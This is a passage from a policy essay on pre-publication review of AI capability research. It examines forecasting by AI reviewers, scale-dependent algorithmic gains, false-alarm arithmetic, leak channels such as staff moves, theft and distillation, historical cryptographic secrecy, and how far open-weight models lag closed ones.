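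All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. The ranking is still useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but the underestimation is a more serious problem for a reviewer looking for the rare very large effect. Scaling all the predictions up would correct the average but also enlarge the errors.

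A reviewer who can run experiments doesn't have to rely on prediction alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code. Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the best human attempt to reach the same score (2.3 times as efficient, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost.

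With a model like this, a review body could test a submitted method cheaply. The tests should be fairly repeatable. When Bansal and colleagues had two different AI models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result with both. But the answers to the tasks in *TasteVal* were quick and easy to check, and each attempt could use at most 40 hours on a single high-end processor. Training a leading model takes far more computation.

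### Gains that appear only at scale

Small tests are least informative about the ideas that have mattered most. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In their main model, they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. They had considered letting the savings vary with scale, but judged from their data that the effect was negligible.

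For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computation each one saved. Most reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual figures for one set of changes gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. A reviewer who took every paper's claimed saving at face value would therefore greatly overestimate their combined effect.

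Two innovations differed in that their computing savings grew with scale. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing a given amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. They estimate that it provided a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. Together, the two innovations account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

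A little algebra shows why such ideas are easy to overlook. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls with computation *C* as A·C^(−a) under the old method and as B·C^(−b) under the new one. Let f(C) be the saving, so that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one does with *C*. Then

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the saving grows with *C*. For example, if a/b = 0.8 and the new method only matches the old one in a test that uses 10^17 operations, it saves a factor of ten in a training run of 10^22 operations, because (10^5)^0.2 = 10. In a test that uses fewer than 10^17 operations, the new method does worse, and a sensible reviewer would set it aside.

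This evidence suggests that reviewers would need to catch very few ideas, perhaps a couple in a decade, but those ideas could look ordinary when they first appear. The hypothetical method that halves training costs would be one of the larger routine improvements, but still tiny compared with the transformer.

Reviewers could ask authors to test each method at several sizes and compare the slopes. This would probably have worked for the transformer, since Gundlach and colleagues saw its steeper slope in networks of about 2 to 29 million parameters, which a university can easily train. However, they knew which comparison to make and had years of other people's experience in tuning transformers. The test might well have failed for Chinchilla scaling, because the two scaling rules gave increasingly similar results within the range tested for the previous rule, and the gap opened up only in larger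 models.

Their estimate has weaknesses. It extrapolates from very small models to the largest of 2023, and it depends heavily on how well anyone could have tuned an LSTM. It leaves about a 6.5-fold gain unexplained relative to the older figure of 22,000. They ran no experiments on better data, and they left out progress since 2023, including methods that train models to reason at length. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, which seems too strong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which also discusses the finding, points out that companies may keep some innovations secret. A count of big ideas based on published work could therefore be too low.

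If the finding is roughly right, it also changes who benefits from publication. An idea that works well only with enormous computing power helps the biggest spenders first. A small group that wants to misuse AI could make little use of it until computing gets cheaper. A review meant to keep dangerous abilities away from small groups could therefore let many such ideas through, while a review meant to slow down the leading companies would look mainly for them.

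### Whether publishing does more harm than good

There is less evidence on how well reviewers judge harm, and it is not encouraging. The American biosecurity board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers within about three months. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two sets of committees reviewed the same papers, and reviewers could flag papers for ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

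If every flag was deserved and the committees flagged independently, each set of committees found only about 13% of the papers that deserved one. Some flags were surely mistaken, which would make the share larger. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag, which clearer criteria might reduce.

Biology has had such criteria for years. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used them to screen 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. They worked only from titles and abstracts.

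1. A program searched for keywords, including the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.
2. The team took the 1,000 most recent of these.
3. GPT-4.1 scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time.
4. The system flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

The system flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, some under more than one of its three groups of criteria. It flagged 114 under the official categories of dual-use research, 142 for work related to pandemic pathogens, and 53 for technical detail that might help someone produce or modify a dangerous agent.

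If the remaining 1,361 papers were similar, the system would have flagged about 550 in all, or 1% of everything posted. Nature's journals flagged one biology paper in 2,600. The rates differ so much partly because the system and the journals were screening for different things.

A flag in this system means that a paper's title and abstract describe the sort of work that biosecurity rules mention. Sharma and colleagues note that it does not mean anyone could use the paper to cause harm. Their example of a flagged paper is a study of how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people, which has an obvious public health purpose. Human experts did not check the flags on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 would worry a biosecurity panel.

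The scores also depended on the model. GPT-4.1's average score for the keyword-filtered papers was about six times that of an open-weight model. GPT-4.1's repeated scores did not agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

The system could miss dangerous papers too. Its published keyword list includes neither mousepox nor horsepox, although papers on either might well mention a listed virus such as smallpox. It also never checked the methods sections, which contain most of the detail needed to repeat an experiment.

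To check that their system was not flagging papers at random, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv papers. The average score was 0.001 out of 5, which was low, as they had wanted. That result also shows that a reviewer of machine learning could not use the biologists' criteria unchanged.

### Warning signs for machine learning

A list of worrying outcomes for machine learning might look like this.

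| Warning sign | What a reviewer would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large saving in computation | Whether the method cuts training computation at least threefold against a well-tuned rival | Authors can understate the gain or compare against the wrong rival |
| A saving that grows with scale | Whether results at several sizes show a steeper slope | Some gains appear only above the sizes tested |
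| A cheap upgrade to existing models | Whether someone with public weights could add a dangerous ability at low cost | The reviewer needs safe tests for dangerous abilities |
| Less need for a data centre | Whether a group could train a large model on ordinary or scattered hardware | Universities would benefit from this too |
| Behaviour that is harder to monitor | Whether the method hides the reasoning that overseers now read | Researchers may not agree on how to measure this |

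A list like this would have flagged some important papers. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reported a large reduction in training time. DeepSeek's recipe for teaching models to reason looks like a cheap upgrade. But Muon would fall below the threefold threshold, because its saving is roughly twofold at best.

Word2vec would probably have qualified too, because it was much faster than its rivals, although it is hard to see how lists of numbers for words could have hurt anyone in 2013. The biologists' criteria partly avoid this problem because many of them describe something harmful in itself, such as making a vaccine ineffective, whereas most of the signs for machine learning describe something useful that could become harmful later. These signs would help reviewers find powerful ideas, but reviewers would still have to judge whether publishing a particular idea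 would be a mistake.

A fixed threshold would also tempt authors to report a saving just below it, such as 2.9 times. Random re-tests, like the audits in the 2026 American policy on pathogen research, would discourage this.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even good reviewers will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous papers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field publishes 30,000 papers a year and 30 of them are dangerous. If reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will catch 24 dangerous papers, miss 6, and flag about 1,500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the papers they flag will be dangerous.

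In general, if a share *d* of papers is dangerous, reviewers catch a share *s* of those and wrongly flag a share *w* of the others, then

share of flags that are right = s·d / (s·d + w·(1 − d))

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 | About 1,500 | 1.6% |
| Reviewers catch every dangerous paper | 30 | 0 | About 1,500 | 2.0% |
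| Reviewers catch only 13% | 4 | 26 | About 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag 1% | 24 | 6 | About 300 | 7% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% | 24 | 6 | About 30 | 44% |
| 300 papers are dangerous | 240 | 60 | About 1,500 | 14% |

Catching more of the dangerous papers barely improves the accuracy of the flags, but wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones improves it a lot. The assumed 5% is not especially pessimistic. NeurIPS flagged 502 of 13,300 submissions (3.8%) for ethics review in 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*), and the NSA saw national security implications in two of 46 cryptography papers (4.3%). The assumed catch rate of 80% may be too high, since the 2021 ethics flags suggest a much lower rate.

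How much the false alarms matter depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads only to a closer reading, they are manageable. Three specialists spending two hours each on every flagged paper would need about 9,100 hours, or roughly five people working full time for a year. If this second panel held back 90% of the dangerous papers and 5% of the harmless ones, it would stop about 22 dangerous papers and 75 harmless ones, a much better ratio. But that would require the panel to make different mistakes from the first reviewers, and people with the same training often make the same ones. If every flag instead meant a six-month delay, the system would hold up about 1,500 harmless papers a year to catch 24 dangerous ones.

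Supporters of review can also reply that nobody needs to screen the whole field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the few companies training the largest models write 600 papers a year and that 15 of these are dangerous. With the original error rates, reviewers would catch 12, miss 3 and raise about 29 false alarms, so 29% of the papers they flagged would be dangerous. They could also test ideas at a scale that no university can afford, which should reduce their errors.

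A review limited to the leading companies would miss dangerous papers from elsewhere, which in this example are half of the 30. How serious that is depends on where the important ideas start. The transformer came from Google and the Chinchilla rule from DeepMind, so the review would have covered both, but it would have missed the blog post that introduced Muon.

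## How withheld research leaks

Even when a reviewer correctly withholds a paper, its authors, their colleagues and managers, and the reviewer still know what is in it. Suppose 200 people know a result and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 82%. The 1% is invented and people's leaks are not fully independent, but limiting how many people know clearly helps a lot.

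### Why an idea is harder to hold than weights

Limiting outgoing data can help protect a model's weights, but it can't stop an employee from remembering a research idea, such as the one behind the Muon optimizer. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A thief has to move all of it, and a company can watch for a transfer that large. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how much data could flow out of the systems that hold its weights.

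In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies. Unlike a weights file, which is nearly useless if only half of it leaks, an idea can give other researchers a very good hint even when they learn only half of it.

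A hint is valuable because most of the cost of a new method is finding out which one works. If a laboratory has 50 promising ideas, only one of which works, and a proper test of each costs $2 million, it will spend an average of $51 million to find the right one by testing them in random order. A rumour that narrows the field to five cuts the average to $6 million, and a rumour that reveals which idea works cuts the cost to $2 million.

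Rivals cannot always learn from cheap tests what they would learn from a rumour, because some methods are worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a design called mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A rival who heard that such a method had worked in another developer's full-size run could skip the most expensive tests.

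The main channels differ in what they carry. The speeds below are rough judgements.

| Channel | What gets out | How fast | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff changing employer | Ideas, knowledge of what failed, sometimes files | Weeks after a hire | Paid leave between jobs; fewer people who know |
| Talk among colleagues | That a result exists, and its gist | Days to months | Telling staff only what they need |
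| Theft | Files, code, internal discussions | Hours to copy, often months to detect | Access limits and monitoring |
| Drafts and peer reviewers | The whole paper | As soon as the draft circulates | A danger check before submission |
| Products | Proof that something is possible, and behaviour to imitate | On release | Hiding the model's reasoning; policing accounts |
| Official publications | The pace and direction of progress | On release | Leaving out detail |

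### Job moves and talk

Trade-secret law does little to protect what people remember. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that the complaint accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it described the conduct of eight departing employees but no misconduct by OpenAI.

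xAI tried again, this time concentrating on one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that version for good on 15 June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to The Next Web (2026). Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises the ruling.

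The litigator Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* that a company in xAI's position has to show that its rival received the secret and used it. That would be very hard to show for a training method, since the rival would use it in a training run that outsiders cannot inspect.

Employers could instead make staff wait before joining a competitor, but California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. Britain is more permissive, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff there out of competing jobs for up to a year on full pay. That is a long time in this field. GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

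News that a result exists tends to leak before the details do. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which had shown promise on school mathematics. The press had learned the project's name and roughly what it was for, but not how to build it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, ten months later. OpenAI was less successful at keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. It declined to describe the model's architecture in March 2023, but by July the research firm SemiAnalysis had published a detailed account of it, which OpenAI did not confirm.

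### Theft

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The *New York Times* reported this in July 2024, more than a year after the company had told its staff. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but access to employees' discussions may be enough to steal an algorithmic insight.

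The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

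Police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train large models.

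In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

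Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but the files still got out. Ding took plans for hardware and software infrastructure, which run to thousands of pages. Stealing a training method would have taken far fewer uploads, or none. We also can't tell from his case how often competent spies succeed, because they are less likely to end up in court.

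### Drafts and reviewers

Authors need to share drafts to get useful criticism, so co-authors, colleagues, a manager and several conference referees may all read a paper before anyone considers whether it is dangerous. The NSA and the American biosecurity board both faced this problem. If papers were checked for danger before submission, referees would no longer see them before the check, but colleagues still could.

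### Products and their outputs

A company that withholds a method usually still wants to sell what the method produces. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model scored higher when it reasoned for longer. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position. But rivals now knew that longer reasoning improved results, and DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

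Rivals can also train models on a product's answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than plain LLaMA, and the project cost less than $600.

Companies have since accused competitors of doing this on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. These figures come from the accusers, who have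 a commercial interest.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, not the method used to train it. If a company halved its training costs with a secret optimizer, the finished model would probably not reveal the optimizer, however many questions it was asked. So if reviewers are worried about the method spreading, they could let the company sell the model while withholding the method. Distillation may still pass on much of the danger if they are worried about what the model can do.

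### What official publications tell rivals

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

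The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

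Outsiders quickly drew conclusions that a competitor could use:

- Pretraining still pays. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory.
- OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model is further ahead.
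- The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combined the chart's labels with public remarks by an OpenAI executive to estimate that five to six months separated two of the company's main pretraining efforts. On this account, the sudden improvement came from fixing old problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once.

Some of this may be wrong, because OpenAI's held-out text is small and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that a change in how the models divide text into tokens distorted the comparison. The chart also doesn't include a method or the amount of computation behind each model, which Raschka would have liked to see because it would show how much of the gain came from better ideas. Still, a laboratory deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on pretraining now has a much better reason to do so.

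OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Pachocki wants companies to use loss to agree on limits to how fast they advance. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's own curve. A reviewer of capability research would face the same trade-off, because outsiders cannot check the pace of progress without learning something about it.

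### Secrets that have held

OpenAI kept its loss record secret from the public for years, even though many employees must have seen parts of it. Employees of rival companies may have heard the gist, but a departing researcher is more likely to remember that pretraining was going well than to remember 13 numbers to several decimal places.

There is also indirect evidence that know-how can stay inside a lab after the basic idea becomes public. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. If both jumps came from large-scale training in reasoning, as the thread suggests, Anthropic needed about a year to get the full benefit of an approach that OpenAI had publicly demonstrated. Others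 attribute Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help with its research, in which case the delay is little evidence that know-how stayed secret.

Such delays may occur partly because much of a leading company's advantage takes more than a sentence to pass on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Datasets are large, like model weights, and a company can guard them in similar ways.

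The experiment used at most 10^19 operations and fairly easy tests, so the split may differ in the largest models. Also, some data improvements are short ideas, such as a rule for filtering web pages. But the result suggests a leaked recipe would often give a rival only part of the benefit.

Secrets seem to last longest when they are bulky, known to few people and not visible in any product. Intelligence agencies have kept some cryptographic discoveries secret for years, but they had all the right conditions, including vetted staff. An AI company that hires quickly and sells its latest model has few of these conditions. Its lead may also be worth less to a thief each year, since SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new generation of closed models.

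### Better security, and the reviewer as a target

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published the most detailed public plan for protecting model weights. It listed 38 ways to steal them and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Reaching that level would probably require government help. RAND also recommended keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and running programmes against insider threats. The last two measures would also help to protect ideas.

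Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models after finding the cryptographic weaknesses, but some critics do not want to leave such decisions to companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat securing the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility. Vetting staff is the most obvious measure against insiders, and potentially the most harmful to research if it excludes foreigners. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favour vetting based on individual risk, so that laboratories can keep recruiting abroad. This seems better targeted than a rule about nationality, though it would probably have missed Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before he began stealing.

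A review body would need at least as much protection as the laboratories, because it would collect the most sensitive results from all of them. The US government has failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 its personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

Suppose ten laboratories each hold three withheld results, and each has a 5% chance a year of a breach that exposes all three. On average, thieves get 1.5 results a year. If a review body with the same 5% risk keeps copies of all 30, the average rises to about 2.9, and there is a 5% chance each year that a thief gets all 30 at once. The thief would also learn which 30 results, out of many thousands, the experts considered most important.

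The body could avoid most of this by keeping no copies and reading each paper on the laboratory's own machines, but its reviewers would still remember what they read. With the 1% risk per person used earlier, adding 15 reviewers to a result that 200 people know lowers its chance of staying secret for a year only slightly, from 13% to 12%. For a result that only 20 people know, the chance falls from 82% to 70%.

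## How soon someone else finds the same result

Even a result that never leaks stops being secret once another group finds it independently. Historians can rarely measure how long that takes, because other groups usually stop looking once the first one publishes. They can measure it for two results in cryptography, because the discoverers kept quiet, outsiders later found the same things, and the dates are now public.

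### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1969 the British military, worried about supplying keys to ever more radios, asked James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, to look into the problem. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a wartime telephone report with the crucial hint. In the scheme it described, the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper hears only noise and the caller needs no key. Ellis realised that written messages might work the same way if the recipient took part in the encryption. In public-key encryption, as it is now called, the recipient announces one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another secret, which unlocks it.

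Ellis proved that such a system could exist but could not build one, and GCHQ's best mathematicians tried for three years without success. Then Clifford Cocks, a number theorist about six weeks into the job, heard about the problem and solved it in half an hour, according to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large primes and announces only the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, *N* is 15, and the message 2 becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. Someone who knows the primes can quickly get from 8 back to 2. An eavesdropper would have to split *N* into its primes, which is easy for 15 but was hopeless for a number hundreds of digits long.

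| Idea | GCHQ's internal report | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| The method now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| A way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

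The last gap is misleadingly short, because Williamson wrote the idea up long after having it. Singh puts the discovery no later than 1975.

NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms that GCHQ did not reveal any of this until 1997. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but this delayed public knowledge of the results by three to seven years at most, and after 1977 the secrecy hid only who had been first.

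Almost no one seems to have gained much from GCHQ's secrecy. Computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the method, so GCHQ could not use it, and foreign governments probably could not have either. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency never understood what it had. Soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do so constantly. The first military device to use public-key encryption came only in the 1980s, after academics had developed the technology openly. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 to ask about the rumours, Ellis replied that "you people did much more with it than we did." Williamson had wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but GCHQ's managers refused.

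### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The second secret was a way of breaking codes. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of a secret key and passes the result through a set of lookup tables. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference instead of the messages. This gets rid of the key. If *a* and *b* are the two messages' inputs to a table, *k* is the key, and ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ, then

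(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the table without knowing the key. Some input differences produce a particular output difference unusually often. In one DES table, one input difference leads to one output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker can chain likely steps through the rounds, recognise pairs that followed the expected path, and use them to work out bits of the key.

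Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, says that his team at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it. The attack on full DES is therefore impractical, because it needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened the American lead in cryptography.

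Outsiders took about 16 years to find the same method. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break a four-round Japanese cipher called FEAL. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did so later that year.

This silence helped some people. Everyone who used DES had a stronger cipher, and the NSA presumably kept a useful tool against foreign codes, though the extent of its use is not public. The silence harmed people who designed ciphers without knowing about the attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) applies it to FEAL, LOKI, Khafre and several other designs of the period, at least in versions with a limited number of rounds. IBM's silence also led many people to suspect that DES contained a deliberate hidden weakness.

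### What lists of simultaneous discoveries can tell us

Two cases are too few to show how long secrets usually last, and these two are a biased sample. Outsiders know about them because someone else rediscovered the results and the original discoverers then said they had found them first. An agency would have no reason to reveal a secret discovery that nobody else has made.

Sociologists have collected much larger samples from open science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton, who examined 264 such cases in 1961, thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others had not stopped working once the first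 result was published.

These lists show that simultaneous discovery is common, but not that most discoveries happen this way, since nobody made a matching list of results that only one person found. The time between matching discoveries also varies widely. For example, Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. The last two figures are close to Merton's, whose cases included 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. Yet in Price's model, 58% of the apples that anyone chooses are chosen by only one person. Chance could therefore produce lists like Merton's even if most discoveries had a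 single discoverer. A reviewer can't safely assume that rivals are about to find every withheld result, or that they are about to find none.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of catching up in machine learning involves models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and training method, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. That same week, the Chinese company Moonshot described a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model.

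Both companies could see o1 and the charts OpenAI had published with it, so this was not a clean case of independent rediscovery. OpenAI had also been working on the idea for longer than 130 days. If the Q* project that Reuters reported in November 2023 was an early form of o1, as many people assume, OpenAI had the idea at least 14 months before a rival published a comparable method. Rivals needed only about four of those months once they could see o1.

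Other groups have found the same result at nearly the same time without such a demonstration. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a method for training variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data resembling their training data. Danilo Rezende and colleagues posted essentially the same method the next month. In September and October 2022, three groups separately posted closely related methods for training image generators to follow smooth paths from random noise to pictures. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately in 2026 may be another example.

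Some ideas take much longer. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule appeared in March 2022, 26 months after the OpenAI rule it corrected. Following the older rule wasted a lot of money at large scales, so anyone training a large model had a strong incentive to find the mistake, but few groups could afford the experiments. Ideas that show their value only at large scales may therefore take the longest to discover.

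### How far open-weight models trail

The most recent evidence concerns whole models. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on the same index and the day its weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days.

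The answer depends a good deal on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for general ability and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also has figures for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can finish. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, combines results from 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions, which developers can train on, from those with private ones.

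| What the estimate compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
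| Public benchmarks (forum post) | 4–6 months |
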